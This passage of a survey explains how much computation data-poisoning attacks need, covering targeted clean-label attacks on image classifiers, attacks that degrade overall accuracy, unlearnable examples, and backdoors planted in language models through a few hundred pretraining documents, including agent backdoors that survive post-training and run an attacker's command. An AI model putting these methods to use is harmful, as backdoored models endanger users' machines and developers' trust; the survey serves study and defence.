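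In *First-Order Efficient General-Purpose Clean-Label Data Poisoning* (2021), Zheng and Li remove the second differentiation. They move the surrogate's parameters slightly in the direction that lowers A, compute the gradient of the poison's loss with respect to its pixels before and after the move, and use the difference to change the poison. The method is close to gradient matching, but it replaces a second derivative with the difference between two ordinary gradients. They report that the attack takes half as long as MetaPoison on large networks such as ResNet. Geiping and colleagues claim a much larger saving, though the two teams measured on different set-ups.

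### The ImageNet estimate

ImageNet has about 25 times as many images as CIFAR-10, and its images are much larger. Geiping and colleagues estimate that MetaPoison would need over 500 GPU-days to poison ImageNet for a ResNet-18. They report that gradient matching needs less than four GPU-hours, which is about 1/3,000 of the time. They ran their timed experiments on RTX 2080 Ti cards, a gaming model from 2018.

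The team measured the four hours but calculated MetaPoison's 500 days from the epoch count, so any overstatement in that count carries over. The calculation also ignores the caching and parallel computing that the team says could lower the figure. The four hours exclude training the surrogate, which the team downloaded. An attacker whose target uses an unusual kind of data might have to train one if no suitable model is available. Even if the 500 days were too high by a factor of ten, MetaPoison would still need 300 times as much computation as the four-hour attack.

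The attack succeeded 80% of the time against a ResNet-18 trained from scratch on ImageNet, after altering about 640 images (0.05% of the training set) by at most 8 intensity levels per pixel. The team usually tested ten targets and trained one ImageNet model for each, so the 80% rate represents about eight successes.

### What the cheaper attack achieves

Gradient matching needs less computation than MetaPoison and also worked more often. On CIFAR-10, with a ResNet-18, a 1% budget and changes of up to 16 steps, gradient matching succeeded in 90% of trials and MetaPoison in 42.5%. The comparison may disadvantage MetaPoison, because its developers had tuned it for changes of 8 steps combined with slight shifts in colour. Geiping and colleagues acknowledge that MetaPoison's settings might explain part of the gap on the smaller network.

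Attacks succeed less often under stricter conditions. *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?*, a benchmark that Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues released in 2020, tests every attack on the same 100 combinations of target and poison from CIFAR-10. Attackers may poison 1% of the training images and change each pixel value by at most 8 steps. They make the poison using ResNet-18, and the benchmark tests it on that network and two others. The table shows the success rates that Geiping and colleagues report for attacks on models trained from scratch.

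| Attack | ResNet-18 | MobileNet-V2 | VGG11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poison Frogs | 0% | 1% | 3% |
| Convex Polytope | 0% | 1% | 1% |
| Gradient matching, one ResNet-18 surrogate | 45% | 36% | 8% |
| Gradient matching, four ResNet-18 surrogates | 55% | 37% | 7% |
| Gradient matching, six surrogates, two of each type | 49% | 38% | 35% |

An attacker who wrongly guesses that the victim uses ResNet-18 may succeed less than a tenth of the time. Against VGG11 victims, adding three more ResNet-18 surrogates did not change the success rate, but adding VGG11 surrogates raised it from 8% to 35%.

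Google's Cloud AutoML, a commercial service that trains models on customers' data, was a harder test because attackers can't see its architecture or training settings. Geiping and colleagues uploaded a poisoned ImageNet dataset with a 0.1% budget and trained on it five times. The attacker's label was the model's top answer in one run and among its top five in every run. They tested a single target and allowed changes of up to 32 steps, four times the benchmark's limit. Huang and colleagues had earlier tried MetaPoison on the same service with CIFAR-10, training 20 models, and succeeded more than 15% of the time with a 0.5% budget. These tests show that poisoning can work even when the attacker doesn't know the model's architecture or training settings, but much less often than in the laboratory.

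### Backdoors with and without optimisation

A backdoor with a fixed trigger needs almost no computation, but a person checking the dataset could notice the visible triggers and wrong labels. Attackers can use computation to hide either the triggers or the labels.

*Sleeper Agent* (Souri, Fowl and colleagues, 2021) uses correctly labelled training images that never contain the trigger. The attack uses gradient matching, but targets images with the trigger instead of a single photograph. It also selects which training images to change and retrains the surrogate while making the poison. Souri and colleagues present it as the first hidden-trigger attack to work on networks trained from scratch, and demonstrate it on ImageNet. Each retraining adds a training run that Witches' Brew doesn't need, so the attack should take noticeably longer on the same data, but the attacker doesn't have to choose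 the target image in advance.

Jha, Hayase and Oh (2023), in *Label Poisoning is All You Need*, leave every image alone and change only labels, as a dishonest worker on a paid labelling platform could. They first train an "expert" model on data with an ordinary backdoor and save its parameters as training proceeds. From one of these saved points θₖ, the expert's next step led to θₖ₊₁. The attack takes the same step on clean images with adjustable labels, arrives at φₖ₊₁, and changes the labels to minimise

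‖θₖ₊₁ − φₖ₊₁‖² / ‖θₖ₊₁ − θₖ‖².

A model trained on those labels follows roughly the same path as the backdoored expert. Finally, the attacker flips only the labels for which the optimisation most strongly favours a wrong class.

On CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-32, flipping 1,000 labels chosen by the computation, or 2% of the total, gave an attack success rate of 99.4% and lowered normal accuracy from 92.4% to 90.7%. Flipping 1,000 randomly chosen labels from the same class gave a success rate of only 16%. Random flipping needed 5,000 labels to reach 95%, and by then accuracy had fallen to 83%, which a developer would probably notice. The computation therefore cut the number of labels the attacker had to control to a fifth or less. It helped less on VGG-19, where 1,000 flips gave a success rate of 48%, and with a trigger of three altered pixels, where they gave 21%.

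Jha and colleagues estimate that the attack takes just under one GPU-hour, with about ten minutes to train one expert and 40 to produce a set of labels, averaged over A40 and RTX 2080 Ti processors. Their main results used 50 experts, which alone would take more than eight GPU-hours, though they found that a single expert worked nearly as well. The whole project used about 2,595 GPU-hours, roughly nine-tenths of which was spent training victim models to measure the results. An attacker can skip those tests, but then won't know whether the poison works until the victim has trained on it.

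The timings for attacks on networks trained from scratch come from different years, processors and tasks, so readers can use the table for orders of magnitude but not to rank the methods.

| Attack | Reported computation | Dataset and model | Hardware and year |
|---|---|---|---|
| MetaPoison | about 6 GPU-hours | CIFAR-10, six-layer network | 2020 |
| MetaPoison, estimate | over 500 GPU-days | ImageNet, ResNet-18 | RTX 2080 Ti, 2020 |
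| Gradient matching | under 4 GPU-hours | ImageNet, ResNet-18 | RTX 2080 Ti, 2020 |
| Label-only backdoor, estimate | just under 1 GPU-hour | average over several datasets and networks | A40 and RTX 2080 Ti, 2023 |
| Gradient matching | up to 1 hour 40 minutes | CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | RTX 4090, A100 and RTX 6000, 2026 |

The 2026 figure, from *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, includes training models from scratch as well as running the attack. The researchers used methods from 2018 to 2020 on newer processors.

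### When the attacker doesn't have the exact photograph

Cinà and colleagues object to measuring success on the same photograph used to make the poison, and their objection applies to all of these targeted attacks. In an example from Geiping and colleagues, an attacker wants a luggage scanner to pass one particular bag but can't fully predict the angle of the scan. The attacker could optimise against many views of the bag at once, but would have to divide the same amount of poison among them. With a 1% budget on CIFAR-10, gradient matching succeeded 90% of the time for one target, 65% for each of two and 36% for each of four. Those targets were unrelated images from the same class. Several views of one bag would have more in common, so the success rate may fall less. The experiment doesn't show how well the attack would work on a view the attacker has never seen.

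Knowing the training data matters less. Geiping and colleagues removed a random half of the victim's ImageNet data, including some of the poisoned images, and the attack still worked in all five runs. With 70% removed, it worked in three of five. An attack can therefore work even if a crawler misses many of the images the attacker posts online.

### Easy and hard targets

An average success rate can be a poor guide for an attacker who has a particular target. The 2026 revision of *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?* tested gradient matching on 100 CIFAR-10 test images of planes, with each of the nine wrong labels, and trained eight victim models per attack. The average success rate was 78.94%, but 58.67% of the 900 attacks worked every time and 17.44% worked less than 40% of the time, even in a white-box setting.

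To predict which images would be hard to attack, the researchers trained 100 models on clean data and recorded how often the models classified each image correctly across all 40 epochs. The attack succeeded 47.28% of the time for the 50 plane images that the models classified most reliably, and 93.83% of the time for the 50 they classified least reliably. The second figure may include cases where clean models already gave the attacker's answer. Across all ten classes, this happened for 1,135 of the 9,000 combinations of image and wrong label, which the researchers removed from a later analysis.

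More poison didn't close the gap between hard and easy images. For ten hard images, raising the poison budget from 1% to 5% increased the success rate only from 64% to 73%. For ten easy ones, a budget of 0.1% still gave a 70% success rate. An attacker who needs one specific, clearly recognisable image misclassified may therefore fail even with five times the usual budget, but one who can choose from a thousand images can pick an easy one and use far less poison.

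Finding an image that is easy to poison doesn't have to take much computation either. Training 100 models for 40 epochs takes a lot, but the researchers also tested a shortcut that needs only a clean model. It finds the smallest single step along −∇A that changes the model's answer to the one the attacker wants. Images that need a smaller step are generally easier to poison. Computing this for all nine wrong labels took 1.3 seconds per image on an RTX 4090. Neither measure is fully reliable. The shortcut was inaccurate for some classes, and on Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes and only 500 training images in each, the images that were hardest for clean models to classify were sometimes the hardest to poison.

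## What does it cost to ruin a model's overall accuracy?

An outsider who controls a few per cent of the training data needs a lot of computation to lower accuracy even modestly. One attack from 2022 ran for 162 hours on eight GPUs and lowered a CIFAR-10 classifier's accuracy by 5.5 percentage points. Someone who can alter every training image can reduce the same kind of classifier to random guessing with almost no computation.

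Lowering a model's overall accuracy is harder than changing its answer for one photograph of a bird, because the poison has to outweigh the clean data on most inputs rather than only the clean images that affect that one answer. Suppose one example in a batch of 100 is poisoned and the other 99 have an average gradient g. To reverse the training step, the poisoned example needs a gradient that points the opposite way and is more than 99 times as long as g. Lowering accuracy is harder still when the attacker doesn't know the victim's model. *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (2018) describes indiscriminate poison that works across models as much harder to make than targeted poison, because a targeted attack only has to change a few predictions.

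Wrong labels alone reduce accuracy very little. Lu, Kamath and Yu (2022), in *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, added mislabelled digits equal to 3% of the MNIST training set. Logistic regression lost 1.52 points of accuracy, but a three-layer network lost 0.05 and a convolutional network 0.01. Even with as many mislabelled digits as clean ones, the two networks lost only about 0.1 points each. This small loss is surprising if the wrong labels followed a fixed rule, as they did in the 3% test, because most digits would then have the right label and one particular wrong label equally often, and the network would have little reason to prefer the right one. Random wrong labels would explain the result better, since the right label would still be the most common.

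### Training a generator to make the poison

Lu and colleagues returned to the bilevel problem with total gradient descent ascent (TGDA). Like some earlier attacks, TGDA uses the implicit gradient and finds the product with the inverse Hessian by conjugate gradients. It saves computation in two other ways. First, it starts from a fully trained model and alternates one update for the attacker with 20 ordinary training steps for the model, instead of retraining the model after every change to the poison. Second, it trains a generator, a small network that turns clean images into poisoned ones, so a single update improves all the poison at once. Earlier attacks optimised images one at a time, and their running time grew with the poison budget.

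In 2022, the team compared the methods on MNIST, using a cluster of T4 and P100 graphics cards and poison equal to 3% of the training set. The min-max attacks in the table avoid the bilevel problem because the attacker maximises the same loss that the victim minimises. Each cell gives the accuracy lost, in percentage points, and the attack's running time.

| Attack | Logistic regression | Three-layer network | Convolutional network |
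|---|---|---|---|
| Min-max | 2.55 in 0.7 h | none in 13 h | none in 63 h |
| Improved min-max | 2.79 in 19 h | 0.22 in 73 h | 0.06 in 246 h |
| Back-gradient | 2.53 in 27 h | 0.37 in 239 h | 0.09 in 2,153 h |
| TGDA | 2.79 in 1.1 h | 1.50 in 15 h | 1.11 in 75 h |

The back-gradient attack on the convolutional network ran for about three months and lowered its accuracy by less than a tenth of a percentage point. Lu and colleagues say that TGDA is at least an order of magnitude faster than earlier attacks, but this holds only for the back-gradient attack, which took 16 to 29 times as long. The improved min-max attack took 3 to 5 times as long as TGDA on the two networks. The basic version was slightly faster than TGDA but did not reduce the networks' accuracy. Some of the difference in speed may also come from the code, because the team ran the earlier attacks using their original code.

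On CIFAR-10, the TGDA attack took 162 hours to lower a ResNet-18's accuracy from 94.95% to 89.41%. It ran on eight GPUs, so if the 162 hours are elapsed time, it used about 1,300 GPU-hours. MetaPoison, a targeted attack adapted to lower overall accuracy, took 108 hours but lowered accuracy by only 2.05 points. Its developers had reported about six GPU-hours for a targeted attack on CIFAR-10, but they used a much smaller network and half as many poisoned images.

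More computation helped the attacker only slightly. Giving the attacker 20 updates for every training step, the reverse of the usual ratio, took ten times as much computation and raised the three-layer network's loss of accuracy from 1.50 to 1.71 points. The size of the training set mattered more. When the team kept the poison at 3% and enlarged the training set, two older attacks, including the back-gradient attack, became less effective. The large effects its developers reported on a dataset of 100 emails are therefore a poor guide to its effect on a full-sized dataset.

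### Choosing the ruined model first

An attacker can avoid simulating training by deciding in advance which bad model the victim should end up with. Lu, Kamath and Yu (2023), in *Exploring the Limits of Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks*, first damaged a trained model directly, by changing its parameters within a set limit. They then looked for poison that would make ordinary training stop at those damaged parameters, w. Training can stop where the total gradient is zero, so the attack, called gradient cancelling, changes the poison to minimise

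½‖g(clean) + ε g(poison)‖²,

where both g's are average gradients at w and ε is the number of poisoned examples divided by the number of clean ones. Since w stays fixed, the attacker never has to retrain anything while making the poison, and each update takes about as much work as an ordinary gradient. The team ran 1,000 epochs of these updates in every experiment but gave no running times. By comparison, they say that an older attack that also aims at a chosen model, but retrains along the way, usually takes weeks on neural networks.

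The same equation shows that some models are unreachable with too little poison. Consider logistic regression with two classes, and look only at the part of each gradient that lies along w. For a badly wrong model, the clean data usually pull towards smaller parameters, since that would make the wrong answers less confident. The poison has to pull just as hard in the other direction. But a poisoned example's pull along w is t/(1 + eᵗ), where t measures how confidently the model gives that example's label, and this expression never exceeds about 0.28. Making the example more extreme doesn't help, because once the model fits it confidently, its gradient shrinks towards zero. If the clean data pull with an average strength of c, the attacker therefore needs

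ε ≥ c / 0.28.

With c = 0.14, for instance, no attack can produce the chosen model, however much computation it uses, unless the attacker adds at least one poisoned example for every two clean ones. Least-squares regression, which predicts a number instead of a class, has no such limit, because a single example's gradient can be as large as the attacker likes.

The team's target on CIFAR-10 was a damaged ResNet-18, for which the threshold was 1.29, or 129 poisoned images for every 100 clean ones. They calculated this with the two-class formula, which they found more accurate in practice than the threshold they proved for ten classes. The proven threshold is about a quarter as high.

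The threshold applies to one particular bad model, and poison below it can still do damage. The damaged ResNet-18 had lost 21.69 points of accuracy. Adding 3% poison lowered accuracy by 13.73 points, 10% by 16.40, and as many poisoned images as clean ones by 18.33. The attacker can also aim for a model with a lower threshold. Halving all the parameters of a logistic regression model leaves its predicted classes unchanged but makes it less confident. On MNIST, this cut the threshold from 1.15 to 0.54, and the damage from 3% poison rose from 23 to 44 points.

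The main experiments behind those results allowed pixel values outside the fixed range of an ordinary image file, so the poison may not exist as an image. An attacker who uploads photographs to the web would have to stay within that range. When the team clipped the poison to the range of the clean data, the drop in accuracy for a convolutional network on MNIST, with 3% poison, shrank from 9.55 to 5.87 points. Restricting the poison to valid images seems to weaken the attack much more on CIFAR-10. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent*, ran gradient cancelling under that restriction, replacing 2.5% of the training set, and accuracy fell by less than one point.

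### New poison at every training step

Gradient inversion requires far more access. *Inverting Gradient Attacks Makes Powerful Data Poisoning* (Bouaziz, El-Mhamdi and Usunier, 2024) assumes that the attacker sees the model's parameters at every step of training and can add new examples to each batch. The attacker doesn't see the clean examples in the batch but has a sample of similar data, which they use to calculate a harmful gradient, for instance one that makes the training step raise the loss instead of lowering it. Then they search for images whose own gradient is as close to it as possible. The search method comes from privacy research, where an eavesdropper uses it to reconstruct a person's data from the gradient that data produced.

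In the privacy version, a solution always exists because real data produced the gradient, but a malicious gradient may not correspond to any image. A CIFAR-10 image has only 3,072 values to adjust, while the gradient has one number for every parameter in the network. Bouaziz and colleagues found that poisoned images were less effective overall than malicious gradients sent directly, but poison making up as little as 1% of the data could still reduce a network to the accuracy of random guessing.

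That 1% isn't comparable with the budgets above, because the attacker makes new poison for each batch. After about 100 epochs, they could have supplied as many different examples as the clean dataset contains. They also have to repeat the search at every step, before the victim's training moves on. An attacker could conceivably have such access in collaborative training, where many participants contribute to a shared model, but not by posting images online and waiting for a crawler. Bouaziz and colleagues call their setting a worst case. They also consider attacks that only stall training, which could be expensive for a company paying for a large training run.

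### Differentiating through a whole training run

Metagradient descent (Engstrom et al., 2025) produces one fixed set of poisoned images, and the attacker needs no access during training. It computes the exact gradient of the trained model's validation loss with respect to those images by unrolling all of training, whereas MetaPoison unrolled only two steps.

Unrolling works backwards through the model's state (the parameters and anything else the optimiser tracks) at every training step. Storing every state takes too much memory, and back-gradient unrolling suffers from rounding errors. The new algorithm, REPLAY, stores a few states and recreates the others by running parts of training again. Each rerun must match the original exactly, so the attacker fixes the order of the data and every other random choice.

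If REPLAY splits a 10,000-step run into ten at each stage, it first trains the model once and saves the state at the start of each 1,000-step segment. It then reruns the last segment, saving a state every 100 steps, and reruns the last 100 steps, saving a state every ten. Finally, it reruns the last ten steps and keeps all ten states in memory. After differentiating back through those, it deletes them and recreates the ten before them.

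In general, with T steps and k segments at each level, REPLAY stores about k × logₖ(T) states and runs training 1 + logₖ(T) times. In the example, k is 10 and log₁₀(10,000) is 4, so it stores about 40 states and does the equivalent of five training runs. For a model with 11 million parameters, 40 copies take up about 1.8 gigabytes, compared with 440 gigabytes for all 10,000. With k = 100, memory rises to 8.8 gigabytes and the number of runs falls to three.

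The differentiation adds more work because REPLAY also has to differentiate the backward pass that ordinary training uses to compute its gradient. This takes two to three times as many operations as the pass itself, and no specialised software exists yet to speed it up. Altogether, one gradient with k = 100 probably takes about as much computation as four or five ordinary training runs, and the attacker needs a new gradient after every change to the poison.

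For standard training, Engstrom and colleagues found that the exact gradient was often infinite and generally useless for optimisation. Validation loss can change so erratically with the training images that the gradient at one point gives almost no information about the effect of even a small step. They therefore looked for training set-ups in which the gradient changes more gradually, a property they call metasmoothness. Testing a set-up for this requires only three training runs, with slightly different data in each. For their classifier, a ResNet-9, useful changes included widening the network, moving its normalisation layers and making its final output smaller. These changes reduced accuracy only slightly.

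The attack replaced 1,000 of 40,000 CIFAR-10 training images, a poison budget of 2.5%. Accuracy fell from 92% to 78%, below the 83% that a single-layer network reaches on clean data. The team trained each test model from new random values, with the data in a new order, so the poison's effect didn't depend on one particular run. A real victim would have no reason to use a metasmooth set-up, so the team also tested the same poison on a standard version of the network. Its accuracy fell from 92.8% to 82.6%, a loss of 10.2 points, which is smaller but still far more than gradient cancelling achieved with valid images.

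The attacker had important advantages, though. They knew the clean training set and the training procedure, and could change the labels as well as alter the poisoned images by any amount within the valid range. The standard network was also closely related to the one used to make the poison. The damage might be much smaller on a very different network, as it was for targeted attacks.

Exact gradients for the bilevel approach can now be computed for networks with millions of parameters, a size at which Cinà and colleagues considered the approach too demanding in 2022. Engstrom and colleagues computed metagradients for models with up to 2 billion parameters, though they used the large ones to select useful training data and tested poisoning only on CIFAR-10. But the gradient is useful only when training is smooth enough, and following it leads only to a local maximum.

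Running time also remains an obstacle. The team did not report it, but their classifier trains in 12 epochs. At four or five training runs per gradient, 100 updates would take roughly 5,000 to 6,000 epochs, about as many as MetaPoison. That is practical for CIFAR-10. For a large language model, a single update could require several times the computation of the developer's entire training run. An attacker would have to use a much smaller surrogate and hope that the poison still worked on the large model.

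The table compares the attacks on CIFAR-10 that make one fixed set of poison. The attacks in the first four rows used ResNet-18 and added poison to the clean data. Those in the last three used ResNet-9 and replaced clean images with poison, so small differences between the two groups mean little.

| Attack | Poison | Accuracy lost | Reported time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels, 2022 | 3% | 0.16 points | none needed |
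| MetaPoison, adapted, 2022 | 3% | 2.05 points | 108 hours |
| TGDA, 2022 | 3% | 5.54 points | 162 hours on eight GPUs |
| Gradient cancelling, 2023 | 3% | 13.73 points | not given |
| Gradient cancelling, valid images only, 2025 | 2.5% | under 1 point | not given |
| Metagradient descent, smooth training, 2025 | 2.5% | 14 points | not given |
| Metagradient descent, standard training, 2025 | 2.5% | 10.2 points | not given |

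### Changing every image

Unlearnable examples are training images with small changes that stop a model from learning anything useful from them. The labels stay correct, and each pixel value typically changes by at most 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. Unlike the attacks above, the methods that create unlearnable examples normally change the entire training set.

Unlearnable examples work by giving the model a shortcut. Suppose every picture of a cat contains the same faint pattern and every picture of a truck contains another. The patterns are much easier to recognise than cats and trucks, so the model learns the patterns instead and then fails on ordinary photographs, which don't contain them. The patterns can be random. In *Detection and Defense of Unlearnable Examples*, Zhu, Yu and Gao (2023) gave each CIFAR-10 class one random pattern and built a linear classifier directly from the ten patterns,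 without training it. It labelled 49,963 of the 50,000 altered images correctly. The best linear classifier they trained on clean CIFAR-10 reached about 47% accuracy.

A network trained on such images scored 100% on altered validation images but 10.46% on clean ones, about what random guessing would give with ten classes. The damage is hard for the victim to notice, because validation images set aside from the collected data will have the same patterns.

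Published methods vary widely in how long they take to alter the training data. Reported times for CIFAR-10 on a single RTX 3090 are about 3 seconds for random class-wise noise, 10 hours for NTGA and 50 hours for RobustEM. Another method alters the training images in the same way as adversarial examples, which are inputs changed to fool an already trained model, and reportedly takes six hours on four GPUs, or 24 GPU-hours. These four figures are unconfirmed and useful only as order-of-magnitude estimates. If they are roughly right, the slowest method takes about 60,000 times as long as the fastest.

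The extra hours barely improve the attack against ordinary training. Zhu and colleagues measured 10.10% accuracy on clean images after training on NTGA's output, compared with 10.46% for the random patterns. Some slower methods are instead designed to make the pattern harder to find and subtract, by giving every image its own rather than sharing one across a whole class. RobustEM is designed to keep the images unlearnable even under adversarial training, a defence that trains the model on deliberately perturbed inputs.

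Speed doesn't matter for an outside attacker, because changing a victim's whole training set requires access to the database where it is stored. But the owner of a photo collection, such as a photographer or a social network, can alter every picture before publishing it, so that anyone who trains on the collection gets a useless model. The changes have to be faint because the owner still wants people to enjoy the pictures.

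This protection has limits even for owners. They can't alter copies that other people have already downloaded. If a company mixes one photographer's altered pictures with millions of clean ones, its model can still learn what a cat looks like from the clean ones, although it may learn little from the altered ones. The patterns are also easy to detect. Zhu and colleagues train a very simple network on a suspicious dataset and treat the dataset as poisoned if the network fits more than about 70% of the examples, because such a network normally can't fit that many clean images. Lu and colleagues note that critics have said this kind of protection gives users a false sense of security.

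### Computation or control of the data?

An outsider who wants to ruin a model is limited more by the clean data they can't change than by computation. That data stays in the training set however much poison they add. When Lu and colleagues used TGDA to add as many poisoned images as there were clean ones, the ResNet-18 still classified nearly 78% of test images correctly. Random patterns that take almost no computation did far more damage because the model had no clean images left to learn from.

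Computation matters more when the attacker can poison only a small, fixed share of the training data. With the same 1,000 images, metagradient descent did at least ten times as much damage as gradient cancelling, and better methods may do more. But the attacker still has to get those images into the training data. Poisoning 2.5% of the data takes 1,000 images in the CIFAR-10 experiment and 10 million in a collection the size of LAION-400M. If the attack succeeds, the victim can see that accuracy has dropped and go back to an earlier version of the model.

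## Do attacks on language models need optimisation?

A simple backdoor in a language model needs no optimisation. Researchers have planted one in models with up to 13 billion parameters using 250 documents that a short program could generate in seconds. Attackers seem to need far more poisoned data if they want the model to do something more useful than produce nonsense and want the backdoor to last until the model reaches its users, but they still don't have to compute gradients.

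### Why a backdoor has to survive later training

Developers train a language model in stages. Pretraining uses hundreds of billions or trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words), mostly from the public web. The loss for each token is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave that token. The resulting model can continue a text, but it doesn't reliably follow instructions. Post-training turns it into an assistant. It usually starts with supervised fine-tuning on example requests and good answers. Preference optimisation then raises the probability of the kinds of answers people prefer. Many developers add reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for solving tasks that a program can check, such as writing a working command.

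Outsiders can poison pretraining data most easily, because developers collect it from websites that anyone can edit or create. Post-training data usually comes from the developer's own staff, contractors or other models. But users only get the model after post-training, which changes the same parameters that the poison changed and so may erase the backdoor before anyone can use it.

### 250 documents

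In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Alexandra Souly, Javier Rando and colleagues trained 72 models from scratch to find out whether larger models need more poison. The models had 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. The team trained each size on about 20 tokens per parameter, a standard ratio for getting the best model from a fixed amount of computation, and also trained the two smallest sizes on half and twice as much data. The datasets ranged from 6 to 260 billion tokens. The team mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the data and trained each combination of model size, dataset size and poison count three times.

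The backdoor made the model produce gibberish whenever the trigger appeared, which is not very useful to an attacker but is easy to measure. Anthropic, which took part in the work, explains that many other backdoors, such as those that produce vulnerable code, can only be measured reliably after fine-tuning. A program assembled the poisoned documents from public text, the trigger and randomly chosen tokens, without using a surrogate model or computing gradients.

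The team measured the attack's success by comparing the perplexity of the model's output with and without the trigger. Perplexity describes how unpredictable a text is. At a perplexity of 50, each token is on average as hard to predict as a random pick from 50 equally likely ones. An increase of 50 already meant noticeably worse text. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents, but with 250 or 500 the increase was above 200 for every model size by the end of training.

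The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contain 420,000 tokens. As a share of the largest dataset, this is

420,000 / 260,000,000,000 ≈ 0.0000016, or 0.00016%.

The same documents made up 0.0035% of the 600-million-parameter model's standard 12 billion tokens, about 22 times their share in the largest run. Earlier work on pretraining had assumed that the attacker controls a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1%. In the largest run, that would have meant 260 million tokens, or about 155,000 documents of the same length.

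A second set of experiments separated the effect of the number of poisoned examples from that of their share of the training data. Souly and colleagues took a 6.9-billion-parameter model from the open Pythia family, halfway through its pretraining, and continued training it with examples meant to implant a backdoor that switched its output from English to German. They varied the share of poison from 0.1% to 5%. The success rate depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had trained on, regardless of how much clean text came between them. The attack needed more poisoned examples when many of them were in the same batch. The researchers suspect the model needs a certain number of separate training steps that include poison. This would help an outside attacker, because 250 documents scattered across a huge dataset nearly always land in different batches.

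Clean data probably do so little to stop the attack because they don't contain the trigger. In an indiscriminate attack, every clean image of a cat counteracts the poison by teaching the model the correct label, but ordinary web text gives the model almost no evidence about what should follow a string that never occurs in it. At least 1,700 further training steps on clean text did slowly lower the success rate of the language-switching attack from nearly 100%, at a speed that depended on how the team had mixed in the poison.

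The pattern also held in fine-tuning. The team fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model with 8 billion parameters, to refuse harmful requests unless the trigger was present. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples barely changed the number of poisoned examples needed. They found the same with GPT-3.5 Turbo, which they fine-tuned through OpenAI's public service.

None of this shows that an outsider could plant a working backdoor in a finished assistant. Souly and colleagues say that they did not demonstrate an attack that persists through realistic post-training, and that more complex behaviours might need more poison. A press report carried in Briefly's *AI models can acquire backdoors from surprisingly few malicious documents* adds that 50 to 100 good examples made the backdoor much weaker and 2,000 almost removed it. But those examples taught the model to ignore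 the trigger, so a developer would have to know the trigger to write them. This result is therefore weak evidence that ordinary post-training, which would not normally include the trigger, has the same effect.

### When the share still matters

A fixed number of documents is enough for a backdoor, but it should not be enough to make a large model worse in general. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-Training Data Poisoning*, study this kind of damage. They trained language models on data with different shares of random poison, ε, and measured Δ, the relative increase in perplexity on clean text. The results roughly followed a power law,

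Δ ≈ C εᵃ,

where the exponent a was generally not a whole number and changed with the size of the model and the length of training.

By a simple argument, the exponent a should be 2. Once training on clean data has reached a minimum, the slope of the loss is zero in every direction. Adding a small share ε of poison moves the parameters by a distance proportional to ε, and near the minimum the loss rises with the square of that distance. Halving the poison should then cut the damage to a quarter. Halder and colleagues prove that this holds whenever the training loss depends smoothly enough on ε and the minimum is well behaved, so a fractional exponent needs another explanation.

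Keeping useful information can conflict with limiting the harm from poisoning, and this trade-off can be solved exactly in a linear regression where rare, extreme examples carry part of the useful information. Training caps the influence of each example at a level τ. A higher cap keeps more of the useful information but lets each poisoned example do more harm. How the harm adds up depends on the amount of clean data per parameter.

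- If each parameter has only a few clean examples, a single poisoned one can outweigh them. The poison hits a share of the parameters proportional to ε and gives each of those a squared error of about τ², so the harm grows as ετ².
- If each parameter has plenty of clean examples, they dilute the poison. Every parameter moves by only about ετ, and the harm grows as (ετ)².

Choosing the best cap in each case gives exponents of q/(q + 2) when clean data are scarce and 2 − 2/q when they are plentiful, where a larger q means that extreme examples are rarer. With q = 2, the exponents are 0.5 and 1, so cutting the share of poison to a hundredth cuts the damage to a tenth when clean data are scarce and to a hundredth when they are plentiful.

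In both cases the damage depends on the share of the data that is poisoned. If C and a stay the same while the clean data grow tenfold, an attacker needs ten times as many poisoned documents to do the same damage. As the clean data grow, a fixed 250 documents soon do almost none. The theory doesn't cover backdoors, so it can't confirm that the number of poisoned documents they need stays constant, but it does suggest why it might. A trigger that never appears in clean text resembles a parameter with no clean examples, so adding clean text about other things would not outweigh the poison.

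This is only an analogy, and even the link between the solvable model and the measured power law is uncertain. Halder and colleagues need several assumptions about the late stages of language-model training to connect the two. They also say the behaviour at very small shares of poison needs more experiments, and their own runs used larger shares than backdoor studies do.

### A backdoor that survives post-training

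Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested what the 2025 experiments had left open. They poisoned only the pretraining data, then trained each model further on clean data, using supervised fine-tuning, preference optimisation and reinforcement learning. This produced agents, models whose output a computer carries out as commands. The backdoor made them run a command of the attacker's choice, which in practice would give the attacker control of the user's machine.

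The team pretrained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on the same 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of which were poison. They tested two kinds of trigger. One was a rare string that the attacker has to put somewhere the agent will find it, such as a web page. The other was ordinary text that can appear in the victim's own requests, so the attacker doesn't have to do anything once the agent is in use. They ran the agent 32 times on each of about 1,000 test prompts and counted how often it produced the attacker's command. The table gives averages over three training runs, after all post-training.

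| Model size | Ordinary trigger, per attempt | Ordinary trigger, at least once in 32 | Rare trigger, per attempt | Rare trigger, at least once in 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 0.7% | 13.1% | 0.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 10.9% | 51.9% | 0.4% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 50.9% | 92.7% | 1.8% | 10.5% |

The 92.7% that Hu and colleagues emphasise is the share of prompts on which at least one of 32 attempts succeeded. They argue that this is the right measure because a deployed agent meets the trigger many times and the attacker needs only one success. That is reasonable if the attacker doesn't care who the victim is, but the 50.9% figure is more relevant to an attacker with a single chance against a particular user.

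With the rare trigger, more attempts helped less than expected. If every prompt were equally vulnerable, a success rate of 1.8% per attempt would give at least one success in 32 attempts on roughly 40% of prompts. The actual figure was 10.5%, so the successes must have been concentrated on a small group of prompts. Results also varied a lot between training runs. The three runs for the 4-billion-parameter model gave between 3.8% and 20% with the rare trigger, and between 87.9% and 96.7% with the ordinary one.

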